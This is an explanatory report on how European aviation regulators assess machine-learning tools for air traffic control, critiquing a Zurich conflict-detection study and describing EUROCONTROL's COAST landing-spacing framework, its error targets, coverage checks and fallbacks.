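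A conventional conflict detector projects each aircraft's path forward and checks whether the paths come too close. This detector works without projecting paths, using only the present state of a pair of aircraft, including their positions, altitudes, speeds and headings. It predicts the smallest distance the pair will reach and whether the pair is a "situation of interest", meaning that the aircraft will pass within 10 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. Classifiers have most trouble near a boundary, so the researchers set the horizontal limit at twice the required 5 nautical miles to keep the boundary away from the real minimum. Both predictions come from extreme gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A person can read any single tree but can't follow the combined effect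 of all of them.

### The AI level and the limit on criticality

EASA first sorts applications by who decides and who acts. At Level 1, a person makes every decision and carries out every action with the system's support. Level 1A systems augment what the person can do, and Level 1B systems help the person make decisions and choose actions. At Level 2, the system may choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees them all and can override any of them. The division of tasks is fixed in advance at Level 2A, while at Level 2B the person and the system share a goal and can redivide the work as they go. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely (3A) or takes no part (3B).

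The Zurich tool belongs at Level 1 because it would only alert a controller. If the same model also sent avoidance instructions to the aircraft, it would move to Level 2 or higher, although its errors would be the same. The level therefore depends on how people use the output, not on how opaque or accurate the model is.

EASA also limits how critical the software may be. European air traffic software can have a software assurance level from 1, the strictest, to 4. For now, EASA will accept a model trained by supervised learning, meaning on examples with known answers, only if no part of the machine-learning component is at level 1 or 2. A model trained without such answers may be used only in level 4 software. EASA says this is because it has little operating experience with its own guidance and doesn't yet have an accepted way to show compliance with some of the harder objectives.

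The applicant also may not lower the assurance level of the parts inside the machine-learning component. A conventional backup might still justify a higher permitted error rate, as AMLAS allows, but it could not justify less assurance work, because EASA's rule concerns the rigour of development.

This limit could rule out a conflict detector before any testing. If controllers mainly relied on the tool to find conflicts, the safety assessment might well put it at level 1 or 2, and no test score would then make it acceptable. A tool that gave an early hint, with the existing rule-based warning still running as a backup, would have a better chance of being accepted.

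### A written domain, and data to match it

EASA asks for the conditions of use at two levels of detail. The operational domain covers the whole system, and the ODD refines it for the machine-learning constituent, which is the model together with the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. EASA wants both because a system-level description is usually too coarse for a developer to work out what data to collect. The operational domain should also record where the permitted range of one condition depends on another, and the planned scenarios should include degraded modes, in which the system doesn't perform as expected.

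The ODD then sets the standard for judging the data. Complete data cover every important part of it, and representative data reflect the mix of cases in the real operation. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, an industry paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that the applicant must define its own requirements for data quality, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels, and verify the data against them. EASA does not prescribe a sample size or a minimum share of the ODD that the data must cover.

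Pérez-Castán and colleagues limited their scope to one sector from 35,500 to 66,000 feet, with mostly cruising traffic, over the first 15 days of a schedule period in June 2019. They did not write a formal ODD or set specific data requirements. The positions came from the OpenSky Network, which collects the signals that aircraft broadcast. They could not include the weather, and the data contain no winter winds and only one season's timetable.

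Conflicts were the scarcest data because controllers prevent them. The researchers shifted flights in time so that aircraft that had crossed the sector separately now crossed it together, but they still found too few cases of lost separation. Their database has 60,469 pairs of aircraft and 2,841,803 samples, each showing one pair at one moment. About 5% of the samples are situations of interest. Shifting flights is a reasonable way to get more encounters, but it makes it harder to show that the data are representative, because controllers ordered some of the recorded turns and climbs in response to aircraft that are no longer nearby after the shift.

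Instead of an ODD, the researchers used the lowest and highest values in the data as limits and proposed to disregard any sample outside them. The lowest altitude in the database is 36,025 feet, so the limits exclude an aircraft at 36,000 feet, an ordinary cruising level inside the sector. The highest is 44,950 feet, more than 21,000 feet below the top of the sector. Someone writing an ODD first would probably have noticed both gaps and either collected more data or narrowed the stated range.

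Limits on single values also miss unusual combinations. The slowest speed in the data is 343 knots and the fastest climb is 2,136 feet per minute. An aircraft doing both at 44,900 feet would pass all three checks, even if the data contained nothing like it. This is why EASA wants applicants to record how operating conditions depend on one another.

### What 99% correct means for pairs of aircraft

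EASA also lets the applicant choose the performance metrics, but requires the applicant to test the model against them on independent data that reflect operating conditions. Pérez-Castán and colleagues compared 15 algorithms for the yes-or-no answer and 17 for the distance, and chose gradient boosting for both. They used 63% of the database for training, 27% for tuning and 10% for the final test.

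| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers: accuracy, precision and recall | 99% each |
| Typical error in the smallest distance (root mean square) | 3.3 nautical miles |
| Real situations of interest missed when an alert needs both answers to agree | 16% |
| Pairs for which the yes-or-no answer changes along the way | 20.6% |
| Distance predictions at the closest point that are statistical outliers | Over 7% |

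A tool that always answered "no" would be right about 95% of the time, so the 99% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Recall is more informative because it measures the share of real situations of interest that the model detects. The typical distance error of 3.3 miles is large compared with a required separation of 5 miles.

To reduce false alerts, the researchers proposed alerting the controller only when both answers indicated a problem. They concluded that the combination was right 99.9% of the time and reduced missed and false alerts together to 0.1%. Their figures contradict this. If situations of interest make up 5% of samples and the combination misses 16% of them, the misses alone come to 0.8% of all samples. The 99.9% can only describe the alerts the tool gives. Requiring two answers to agree reduces false alerts but increases missed ones, and here it raised the misses from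 about 1% to 16%.

Most of the missed cases involved aircraft that would pass between 5 and 10 miles apart, which is legal, but 4.5% were real conflicts. At those rates, the combination would miss about 22,700 samples across the whole database, including about 1,000 conflicts. The paper doesn't give the total number of conflicts, so readers can't calculate the share that the tool misses, which is the figure most needed for a safety assessment.

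The researchers set one acceptance criterion, that performance on the test data should differ from earlier performance by no more than 5 to 10%. The observed difference stayed within 8%, which they counted as a pass, although 8% meets a 10% limit but not a 5% one. The criterion also checks only consistency, so a model that performed equally badly on both sets would meet it. EASA asks for a generalisation bound of the kind described for the braking system, but the study gives only the observed difference.

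The reported gap may understate the true one. The paper describes allocating individual samples at random and mentions no step to keep all the samples of one pair in the same set. Each pair contributes 47 samples on average. If one moment went into the training data and the next into the test data, the model would be tested on a near-copy of a sample it had trained on. The distance check in the Airbus method described earlier would catch such near-duplicates.

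### Errors that grow as the aircraft approach each other

Pérez-Castán and colleagues then ran a check that the EASA process did not require, measuring how prediction accuracy changed as two aircraft approached their closest point. The distance errors grew as the aircraft got closer. The accuracy of the yes-or-no answers held steady for most of the approach, then also got worse at the very end. The team had assumed that predictions would improve, since less can change in the remaining time.

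In the last 15 seconds, more than 7% of the distance predictions were outliers, while the researchers thought anything above 1% should be unacceptable. For three of the four pairs they plotted, the errors were within about 2 miles, but for the fourth, the error jumped by up to 8 miles from one prediction to the next. The model also predicted some negative distances.

The researchers found no clear explanation. One possible cause is that the final time group has almost twice as many samples as the one before. Many pairs are already moving apart when they enter the sector, so their first sample is also their closest and falls in the final group. The researchers suggested filtering these pairs out.

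Another possible cause is that the model never learned simple geometry. When two aircraft are at their closest point, the smallest distance they will reach is their current distance, which can be calculated from the inputs. A conventional program would calculate it exactly, but a set of decision trees approximates it in steps and can get it wrong. A developer could add a few lines of ordinary code to reject negative distances or to compare each prediction with the current distance. Under EASA's scheme, that code would be part of the machine-learning constituent and would need testing with it.

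The other troubling result is that the yes-or-no answer changed at least once for about one pair in five. The correct answer for a pair stays the same until the closest point, so each of these pairs received at least one wrong answer. This can happen despite a 99% score on single samples because most pairs supply many samples, and one error among them is enough. A controller would see alerts appear, vanish and return. Averaging the last few predictions, as the researchers suggest for the distances, would steady the display but also delay some alerts.

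Pérez-Castán and colleagues conclude that EASA's process lacks an analysis over time, and that one overall figure for accuracy or error cannot describe a tool whose performance depends on when it makes the prediction. Under EASA's guidance, an applicant may choose a metric that accounts for time, such as the share of conflicts detected at least two minutes ahead, or may choose overall accuracy, which would not reveal this dependence.

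### From the trained model to the deployed one

The usual picture of aviation development is a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA adds another V for data and training, which makes a W. Under the W, the applicant has to verify the model twice, once after training and again after converting it into the software and hardware that will run it.

Converting a trained model for deployment can change its outputs. Developers train on powerful computers and often deploy on other equipment, with a different programming language or fewer digits per number. For example, a decision tree might test whether two aircraft are less than 12.5 miles apart. If the deployed version rounds 12.4996 up to 12.5, the pair takes the other branch, and the predicted distance can change abruptly. The applicant has to document each conversion and show that it doesn't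 degrade the model's behaviour. EASA gives no figure for how closely the two versions must agree, so the applicant also has to choose that tolerance.

Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to establish this agreement by comparing the models after putting the whole component together, because checking the pieces of software and hardware separately isn't enough. The Zurich study covered only steps three to six of the eleven in the W, from data management to verification of the trained model. It left out the system requirements at the start and the implementation and integration at the end, so it did not make this comparison. The missing requirements weaken the result more than the missing later steps do, because without them no one can judge whether an error of 3.3 miles is good enough.

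### Explanations for engineers and for users

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how an application produces its results. It distinguishes two kinds by who needs the information. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification staff, maintenance staff and accident investigators. Operational explainability is for end users such as controllers and pilots.

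The engineers and investigators want details of the model's inner workings that would only distract a controller. EASA expects explanations for them to connect inputs with outputs, reveal biases in the data, and locate the model's boundaries and the regions where it performs poorly. The Zurich team needed such an explanation when their model's errors grew near the closest point and they could not say why. They left explainability for later work because they thought it depends mainly on what the controller needs to know and when. Under EASA's division, explaining the growing errors is part of development, and an authority could reasonably ask for that explanation before any controller saw the tool.

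EASA does not define a score that an explanation must reach. It accepts that an applicant may not always be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective. In that case, it asks for extra safety measures to address the remaining risk. For the conflict detector, the obvious measure is to keep the conventional warning tool running alongside it.

### What is in force and what is still a draft

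None of this guidance is binding yet. The proposed third issue of the concept paper is dated 3 June 2026, according to an EASA paper for a conference of civil aviation directors (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge, and Level 3 systems. EASA (2026) gives 12 August as the deadline for comments and calls this the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. Issue 2 excludes reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. It covers only models that the developer has frozen before approval, so it would not cover a detector that kept learning from each day's traffic.

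The binding rules are to come from a separate process. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a formal draft of "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI in aviation. On its page for the notice, EASA describes the draft as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The draft covers systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

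The draft is general and does not adapt the rules for any branch of aviation. EASA intends to do that in a second proposal. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (2025) expected that proposal in 2026, but it had not appeared by the time of AVweb's report. EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base it on Issue 2 and list the laws that EASA means to amend, including Regulation 2017/373, which governs changes to air traffic services, and the regulation on equipment attestation. Until those amendments take effect, a provider with a machine-learning tool still makes its safety argument under the general rules, and can use the concept paper to guess what the authority will ask.

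The industry standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE and SAE International have been writing it together since 2019 under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. It is supposed to do for machine learning what ED-109A and related standards do for ordinary software. The draft went out for comment in August 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. In the same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft and now gives the target as 31 December 2026.

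Its first edition will cover only models that developers train by supervised learning and then freeze. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that on aircraft it will apply only to assurance levels C and D, the less critical ones, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. A study of what reinforcement learning would need is due in mid-2027.

### A gap in the research programme's own method

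Most new air traffic tools in Europe come out of SESAR, the European programme for research on modernising air traffic management. SESAR has its own validation method, in which a project takes an idea through successive levels of technical maturity, with trials and set documents at each level. HUCAN, the research project on certifying advanced automation, compared this method with Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper to see whether a project that satisfied SESAR would be ready for the regulator.

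SESAR and EASA both cover operational concepts, safety, security, ethics and human factors, but with different priorities. SESAR treats safety as one of several kinds of performance, and a project may pursue capacity or efficiency as long as it preserves safety. EASA judges every kind of technical performance by its effect on safety. SESAR also has more mature methods for studying how people work with a system. Lanzi and colleagues argue that EASA lacks standard methods and AI-specific indicators for this.

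They found nothing in SESAR's method that corresponds directly to learning assurance. Their own toolbox of 15 assessment methods has none for it either, because they judged that other projects had already produced enough. They call the comparison preliminary and say a fuller one is needed. If the finding holds, a conflict detector could pass a series of simulator trials with controllers while its team still had no evidence that the training data covered the ODD. The controllers would have tested it on a few dozen scenarios, and the regulator would also ask how it performs in the others.

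One suggested remedy would take little extra work, because SESAR projects already write a description of the operational environment and a technical specification. These documents could include the operational domain and the operational design domain (ODD) in a semi-formal notation. That would have helped in Zurich, where the altitude limits came from the data instead of from a decision about where the tool should work.

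For a conflict detector, HUCAN's seven-step assessment cycle might run as follows (the details are invented):

1. The team, controllers and the authority agree that the scope is one sector, and that the tool should detect conflicts at least two minutes ahead.
2. They describe the tool, the controllers' tasks and the assumptions behind both.
3. They list conditions that vary, such as late position reports, storms and busy controllers.
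4. They combine these into critical scenarios. A storm makes two aircraft turn towards each other, say, while the controller is dealing with a third.
5. They assess each scenario, by calculation or in a simulator.
6. They compare the combined results with the criteria, and then change the design, move on to the next level of maturity, or refine the assessment.
7. If the results are too uncertain to support a decision, they gather better data or improve the methods and repeat step 5.

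The storm scenario would expose the lack of weather data, which an average score on fine days in June cannot do. Fixing the criteria at the start also prevents a team from choosing them to fit the results. But the Zurich researchers discovered only afterwards that their criterion should have depended on time. A project repeats the cycle several times as the design matures, so a team can correct such a criterion in the next round. It should then test the tool against the new criterion on fresh data, because the team wrote that criterion after seeing the earlier results.

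A panel of regulators (including EASA), developers and researchers found the approach sound, but the developers said it was difficult to apply and asked for practical guidelines.

### Who should set the figure

The best argument for leaving thresholds to applicants is that the same figure means different things in different tools. On the Zurich database, even a 1% error rate amounts to about 28,400 wrong samples in a single sector, or 1,900 for each of the 15 days of traffic. For the braking system, a network that misses 10% of images could be good enough. No single limit set by EASA would suit both, and the Zurich results show that even within one tool the error depends on when one measures it.

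EASA's own justification, given in its 2026 conference paper, is that the effort of assurance should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the output. An AI-based tool may need no qualification at all if someone independently checks everything it produces. Fixed thresholds would also become outdated quickly in such a fast-changing field, and applicants might build their models to meet them and neglect everything else.

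Applicants complain that they can't tell what will be enough. Bezzecchi and colleagues want regulators to publish more detailed interim guidance for common uses of AI to make expectations clear, and warn that duplicated work on the two sides of the Atlantic could make some applications too expensive to pursue. The 5 to 10% margin in the Zurich study is the sort of figure researchers choose when nobody gives them a better one. An authority with no reference values is not much better off, because it has to judge each applicant's number case by case.

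According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries instead that ED-324 concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to the deployed product. It wants applicants to set requirements for the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the ODD, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Applicants would then have to show that the deployed system meets these requirements. This would specify what to measure more clearly than EASA's guidance does, but applicants would still choose the values.

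The FAA has settled the details case by case. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a function it chose for its low criticality. The company and the agency agreed on how it could demonstrate compliance and recorded the agreement in a formal paper. An applicant with such an agreement knows what it must demonstrate before testing begins, but the next applicant benefits only if the agreement becomes public.

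EASA could go further without fixing a universal number by requiring every applicant for a conflict detector to state the highest share of conflicts the tool may miss at a given warning time, derive that share from the safety assessment, and count results by encounter instead of by sample. The Zurich study would have failed this requirement because it stated no such share. Meeting it would be hard even for a good tool. If a provider allowed one missed conflict in 1,000, the tool would have to detect about 3,000 independent conflicts without a miss, by the calculation used for the braking system. Recorded traffic from one sector will not contain that many, so most would have to come from simulation or from shifted flights like those in the Zurich study, and the authority would have to decide whether to accept these as representative.

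## Landing spacing with a target error rate and a fallback

EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe, has developed a tool for spacing landing aircraft that starts from a target error rate, the kind of figure the Zurich study lacked. The service provider sets this rate, which is the highest share of wrong outputs it will accept. The developers use it to size the safety margin, to decide which flights the machine-learning models may handle, and to test the finished system. Flights the models may not handle go to a simpler, more cautious fallback method. *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance* (De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, 2022) sets out this approach and applies it to three tools, of which the landing tool is the most developed.

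### Spacing by time instead of distance

Every aircraft leaves a wake of spinning air that can upset the one behind, so controllers keep a minimum distance between landings. Cappellazzo, in *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions*, presents a European scheme in which an A320 must stay 5 nautical miles behind an A380. At an airspeed of 140 knots in still air, the A320 covers that distance in 129 seconds. Against a 30-knot headwind, it moves over the ground at only 110 knots and needs 164 seconds. A fixed distance therefore lowers the landing rate in a strong headwind, although a wake fades or drifts away mainly with time. Time-based separation holds the 129 seconds constant, which in this wind shortens the gap to 3.9 nautical miles. At a busy airport, cutting the average time between landings from 100 seconds to 90 raises the landing rate from 36 an hour to 40.

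Controllers can't make this conversion in their heads for every pair, so the tool shows two marks on the radar display. The inner mark shows the gap the pair must have at the end of the approach, given wakes, runway occupancy and the radar minimum. The outer mark is further back because the gap shrinks when the leading aircraft slows to its landing speed before the follower does. While the leader flies at 135 knots and the follower at 160, the gap shrinks by about 0.4 nautical miles a minute. To place the outer mark, the tool must predict how both aircraft will slow down.

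Machine learning is supposed to improve that prediction. According to SESAR's *Enhanced optimised runway delivery for arrivals (eORD) with machine learning*, more accurate speed profiles should reduce the spacing for most aircraft pairs. De Petris and colleagues estimate up to 5% more landings in peak hours in light wind, and a larger gain in strong wind.

### An average and a buffer

COAST (Calibration of Optimised Arrival Spacing Tool) is EUROCONTROL's pipeline for training the models on one airport's traffic and weather records. Its first part predicts how long an aircraft will take to reach the runway from a given distance, with a separate model for each distance. Aircraft on final approach follow the same line over the ground, so the models only have to predict time. They are elastic nets, a form of linear regression with weights that a person can read. Elastic nets keep those weights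 small and drop inputs that add little.

The next part, the buffer model, adds a safety margin. To train it, the developers replay recorded landings and calculate the gap each pair would have had if the controller had placed the follower exactly on the mark. The buffer has to cover any shortfall from the required gap. The calculation assumes that pilots would have flown the same speeds from a different starting point, which may not always be true. The buffer model uses gradient boosting, like the Zurich conflict detector, so it accounts for most of the system's opacity.

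For a 2% target, the buffer model is trained to predict the 0.98 quantile of the shortfalls, the amount that is large enough in 98% of cases. For example, if the errors of the average prediction are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, the buffer is 12.3 seconds. This technique finds the right quantile only under perfect training conditions, which developers seldom achieve, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the sequel to the 2020 study by EASA and Daedalean. Someone therefore has to check whether the trained model's buffers are large enough in 98% of cases.

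De Petris and colleagues recommend using one model to predict the average and another to predict the margin, so that reviewers can examine the expected behaviour separately from the allowance for uncertainty. A single model could predict both.

The target limits how often the gap falls short but not by how much. Shortfalls of one second and 20 seconds each count as one error, so a provider would probably want a separate limit on large shortfalls.

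### Where the target comes from

The service provider sets the target in its local safety assessment and agrees on it with the authority. De Petris and colleagues use 2% only as an illustration. They suggest deriving the real figure from experience, such as how often aircraft at the airport land too close together today. Radar records make this baseline easier to measure than those for most air traffic tasks.

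A target of zero would require unrealistically large gaps. De Petris and colleagues add that some errors are tolerable because other safeguards exist, including the margin that controllers leave above the minimum. A target equal to today's rate of under-spacing doesn't depend on that margin, because the replay assumes that controllers add none. A provider should be careful about using the margin to justify a looser target, since it may well shrink as controllers come to trust the marks.

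The tool also has to meet the target error rate across different combinations of conditions, because a low average error rate could hide a rare situation in which the tool fails every time. De Petris and colleagues call this consistency homogeneity, and they define a safety-critical application as one that requires it.

Suppose the prediction errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds on the 80% of landings in calm weather and 8 seconds on the 20% in gusty weather. A single buffer of 10.3 seconds gives an overall error rate of 2%, but almost all the errors happen in gusts, when about one landing in ten is too close. Buffers of 6.2 seconds in calm weather and 16.4 seconds in gusts give each group a 2% error rate. The average buffer also falls to 8.2 seconds, so in this case equalizing the error rates increases capacity as well as safety.

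Pairs of aircraft with the same error rate can still differ in risk. A light aircraft that comes too close behind a heavy one may be in more danger than a jet that comes too close behind a similar jet, so a provider could reasonably set a stricter target for light aircraft following heavy ones.

### Which flights the models may handle

Coverage functions determine where the tool may use the models. Each function checks on fresh data whether the error rate for each value of a feature, such as aircraft type, airline, runway or wind band, meets the target with enough confidence. De Petris and colleagues describe this as identifying the models' ODD from data. COAST sets the boundary by measured performance, whereas the Zurich limits came from the highest and lowest values recorded in the data.

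By the zero-failure calculation used for the braking system, an aircraft type needs 149 error-free landings to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 2%. The table applies the same standard to four invented types.

| Aircraft type | Landings checked | Errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Method used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 149 | 0 | 2.0% | Models |
| B | 60 | 0 | 4.9% | Fallback |
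| C | 1,000 | 12 | 1.9% | Models |
| D | 1,000 | 20 | 2.9% | Fallback |

Type B had no errors in 60 landings, but it goes to the fallback because a type with a 4% error rate could easily have no errors in so few landings. Type D has plenty of data but also fails, because its observed error rate is exactly 2%, the buffer model's target. If its true rate is also 2%, more data is unlikely to show that the rate is below 2%.

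Developers can avoid this by accepting an upper bound slightly above the target. COAST does this by counting a feature as covered if the bounds are "close enough to the design criteria". De Petris and colleagues give no figure for how close. An authority should ask for one, because type D would pass with a tolerance of one percentage point.

Alternatively, the developers could aim the buffer at the 0.99 quantile. With a true error rate of 1%, a type with 1,000 landings would pass about four times in five. In the example with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, the buffer would grow from 12.3 to 14.0 seconds. If landings are otherwise 90 seconds apart, the airport would handle about seven fewer landings every ten hours.

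Like the images of taxiway signs, the landings have to be reasonably independent, so 149 landings spread over a year are better evidence than 149 from one morning in the same wind.

### What the fallback can and cannot show

For flights that the models may not handle, COAST falls back on the aircraft type's average airspeed in the current surface headwind band and the expected wind along the approach. If a type is too rare to give a useful average, COAST uses the worst case for its wake category. The fallback uses high quantiles of the buffers seen in training, chosen according to the leading aircraft's type, the follower's wake category and the headwind band.

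De Petris and colleagues say this preserves safety with little loss of capacity, because uncovered pairs are by definition rare. That is true of type B, which lacks data, but type D could be one of the most common aircraft at the airport. The extra spacing behind or ahead of it would then use up much of the capacity the tool was meant to gain.

The safety claim is also hard to test, because the 60 landings that are too few to approve the models for type B are also too few to approve the fallback. Even if the fallback makes no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate is still 4.9%. Confidence in the fallback must therefore come mainly from an expert's ability to read the rule and see that it leaves more room than the type is likely to need.

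### A combination that fails unnoticed

COAST mostly checks features one at a time. A flight may use the models if its airline and aircraft type each pass. A pair may use them if both flights, the runway, and the combination of the two wake categories and the wind all pass. Checking the other features separately assumes that their effects are independent, which De Petris and colleagues call a strong and usually unrealistic assumption.

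The paper's example concerns lost capacity. Suppose an airline has 45 errors in 9,000 landings with one aircraft type and 200 errors in 1,000 landings with another. Its overall error rate is 2.45%, so the airline fails, and the tool uses larger gaps for both types, even though the first type's error rate is only 0.5%.

The opposite case is more dangerous. In the invented figures below, one airline flies one aircraft type in an unusual way, perhaps slowing down earlier than other airlines.

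| Group | Landings | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline, other aircraft types | 9,500 | 57 | 0.6% |
| The aircraft type, other airlines | 9,500 | 57 | 0.6% |
| The airline flying this type | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| The airline, all types | 10,000 | 157 | 1.57% |
| The aircraft type, all airlines | 10,000 | 157 | 1.57% |

The airline and the aircraft type both pass, with upper bounds of about 1.8% on their error rates. The models are therefore used for the combination of the two, even though their error rate there is 20%, ten times the target. The combination makes up only 5% of each group, so it adds one percentage point to each group's error rate.

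A joint check of airline and aircraft type would catch this, since 500 landings are more than enough to detect an error rate of 20%. Checking every feature jointly would take far more data. With 50 airlines, 30 aircraft types, four landing directions and three wind bands, there are 18,000 combinations. Giving even a tenth of them 149 landings each would take about 268,000 landings, more than a year's traffic at 40 landings an hour for 16 hours a day. De Petris and colleagues note that combined checks leave fewer samples in each group, so more flights end up on the fallback. A reasonable compromise would be to jointly check the features that experts expect to interact, starting with airline and aircraft type.

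### Two tests of the whole chain

After building all the parts, the developers test them together. Both of COAST's tests examine the distances that controllers would see on the display, because errors in the separate models may cancel out or add up.

The local test uses new records from the same airport. The developers check whether the marks meet the design criteria overall, then for different kinds of pair and different winds. This directly measures what the target specifies. But it would miss the failure in the table above unless someone also broke the results down by airline and aircraft type together, and it covers only conditions that have already occurred at the airport.

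For the generic test, the developers invent inputs based on operational experience and local traffic statistics, and include very rare events. They compare the results with those of an analytical model, a set of readable equations that uses only aircraft type and wind. Its parameters come from a separate data set. The two sets of results should broadly agree, but the learned models should allow smaller buffers in common situations because they use more information, and the whole chain should be more conservative in rare ones.

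The developers also check the following:

- whether the results change much when they alter the training data slightly;
- edge cases, where one feature is at the limit of the ODD;
- corner cases, where most or all of the features are at their limits at once and the situation could really happen;
- inputs with values that never appeared in training, such as a new aircraft type.

The generic test can reveal an absurd answer that no recorded landing would have triggered, but it can't give an error rate because nobody knows how far apart the invented aircraft should have been. When the learned models and the equations disagree, an expert has to decide whether the models have learned something real or made a mistake. De Petris and colleagues set no limit on the size of an acceptable disagreement. Their paper reports no measured error rates from any of the airports, so readers can judge the method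 but not how well it worked.

### Why the data must be kept apart

The full method needs four independent datasets: one for the average models, one for the buffer models, one for the coverage functions and the fallback, and one for the final test. The landing tool uses three because its average and buffer models share a dataset.

Training the buffer model on the same data as the average models makes its buffers too short if the average models fit that data too closely. Suppose the average models' errors have a standard deviation of 3 seconds on the training data but 5 seconds on new landings. A buffer model trained on the same data will set a buffer of 6.2 seconds, based on the smaller errors. On new landings, that buffer will be too short about 11% of the time instead of 2%. The coverage functions use fresh data, so they should detect the problem and will send many flights to the fallback.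 This still protects safety but makes the tool less useful. A buffer model trained on separate data would have allowed for the larger errors.

The coverage data can't double as the final test either, because some groups will have passed on them by luck.

Dividing the records causes the most trouble for rare aircraft types. A type needs about 600 landings to have 149 in the coverage set if developers split the records into four equal parts, or about 450 if they split them into three.

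### Departures and wakes

EUROCONTROL has applied the same five-part design to departures. Its tool shows the tower controller a countdown to when the next aircraft may be cleared for take-off. Four models predict how long and how far the aircraft rolls along the runway, how quickly it climbs and how its airspeed builds up. One buffer model covers the errors of all four and the variability of the wind. The developers assumed that climb and airspeed don't depend on wind, which let them train those two models without wind data but leaves more for the buffer to cover.

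The wake tool for arriving aircraft departs further from the design. Frigerio, De Visscher and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Pairwise Wake Vortex Separations for Arrivals Using Predictive Machine Learning Models*, explain that the standard wake minima are safe in all conditions but larger than necessary in some weather. The tool uses weather data and laser measurements of earlier flights' wakes to estimate when a smaller gap is safe. One model predicts when both of an aircraft's wake vortices will have drifted far enough from the runway centreline, and another predicts when both will have weakened enough. Either condition is sufficient, so the tool uses the shorter time.

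The wake tool uses a support model instead of coverage functions to check whether the training data included enough cases in similar wind. If there were too few, the controller applies the ordinary distance minimum. This fallback is easier to defend than the one for landings because controllers already use it. De Petris and colleagues had run only the local test on the wake and departure tools.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

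The support model is a form of out-of-distribution detection, which checks whether a new input resembles the data on which the developers measured performance. Such detection can use any measure of resemblance, and coverage functions use a short list of named features. Cima and colleagues treat out-of-distribution detection as essential because a statistical guarantee holds only if the development data and the inputs in service come from the same distribution.

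Their example is a network that looks for other aircraft in camera images. Developers can monitor a list of explicit conditions, such as altitude, time of day and brightness. The list is easy to understand, but it has to stay fairly short and contains only what the developers thought of. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, so more powerful methods compress it first, for instance with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce an image to a few numbers and then rebuild it.

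If the compressed data look unusual, the original images are unusual, but images can also be unusual in a way that the compression removes. COAST's features can likewise omit what makes a flight unusual. If a flap fault made a flight approach unusually fast, the coverage functions would still pass it to the models if its aircraft type, airline and wind conditions were familiar.

Detectors are therefore never certain. They sometimes reject ordinary inputs, which in landing spacing wastes capacity, and sometimes accept unfamiliar ones. Cima and colleagues want developers to quantify the probability that an unfamiliar input goes undetected. Suppose one landing in 200 is unfamiliar, the detector misses a tenth of these, and the models fail on half of those it misses. That adds only 0.025 percentage points to the error rate. But the detector's miss rate is hard to measure, because the unfamiliar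 landings that developers can collect or invent are mostly of kinds they have already imagined.

Some engineers would go further and let a monitor and a fallback take the place of assurance for the model itself. A standard for drones from the standards body ASTM describes such a design, in which a trusted monitor switches control from a complex function to a simple recovery function. EASA doesn't accept it as a means of compliance, and Cima and colleagues reject it as a general substitute for guarantees, for several reasons:

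- A safe recovery may be the hardest part to design. A taxiing aircraft can usually brake to a halt, but standing still on an active runway may be more dangerous than moving.
- Recognising danger can be as difficult as the original task. A monitor that could reliably tell when the network had missed an aircraft would itself have to be able to find aircraft.
- Switching between two systems can produce behaviour that neither shows alone.
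- Even a perfect monitor shows only that failures won't go unnoticed. The model may still fail so often that it is useless.

The first two objections are much weaker for landing spacing, because a larger gap is nearly always safer and a computer can look up an aircraft type or wind band without solving the original problem. The last objection doesn't undermine COAST's safety case, because the developers measure the models' error rate as well as providing a fallback. If too many flights needed the fallback, the tool would fail commercially before it became unsafe.

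If the wind crosses from one band to another during an approach, the tool may switch methods and the mark may jump while the controller is working to it. The framework of De Petris and colleagues covers only training and validation, so a provider would have to test for such jumps in the finished display.

The framework doesn't include live monitoring either. The coverage functions would send a new airline's flights to the fallback because they have no data on it. But they would not detect that a familiar airline had told its crews to slow down later, and the models would keep applying buffers that no longer suited its flights. A provider could detect this by comparing each group's count of shortfalls during operation with the target, and could remove a group from coverage when its count rose too high.

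### Progress towards service

No airport appears to have put COAST-trained models into service since 2022. The three tools came from a SESAR project that ended in June 2023. CORDIS's *Airport airside and runway throughput*, the project's report in the European Union's research database, lists ten solutions that used machine learning or other advanced technologies to improve separation on arrival and departure. Preparation for deployment starts at maturity level V3; four of the solutions had reached V2 and six were still working towards it.

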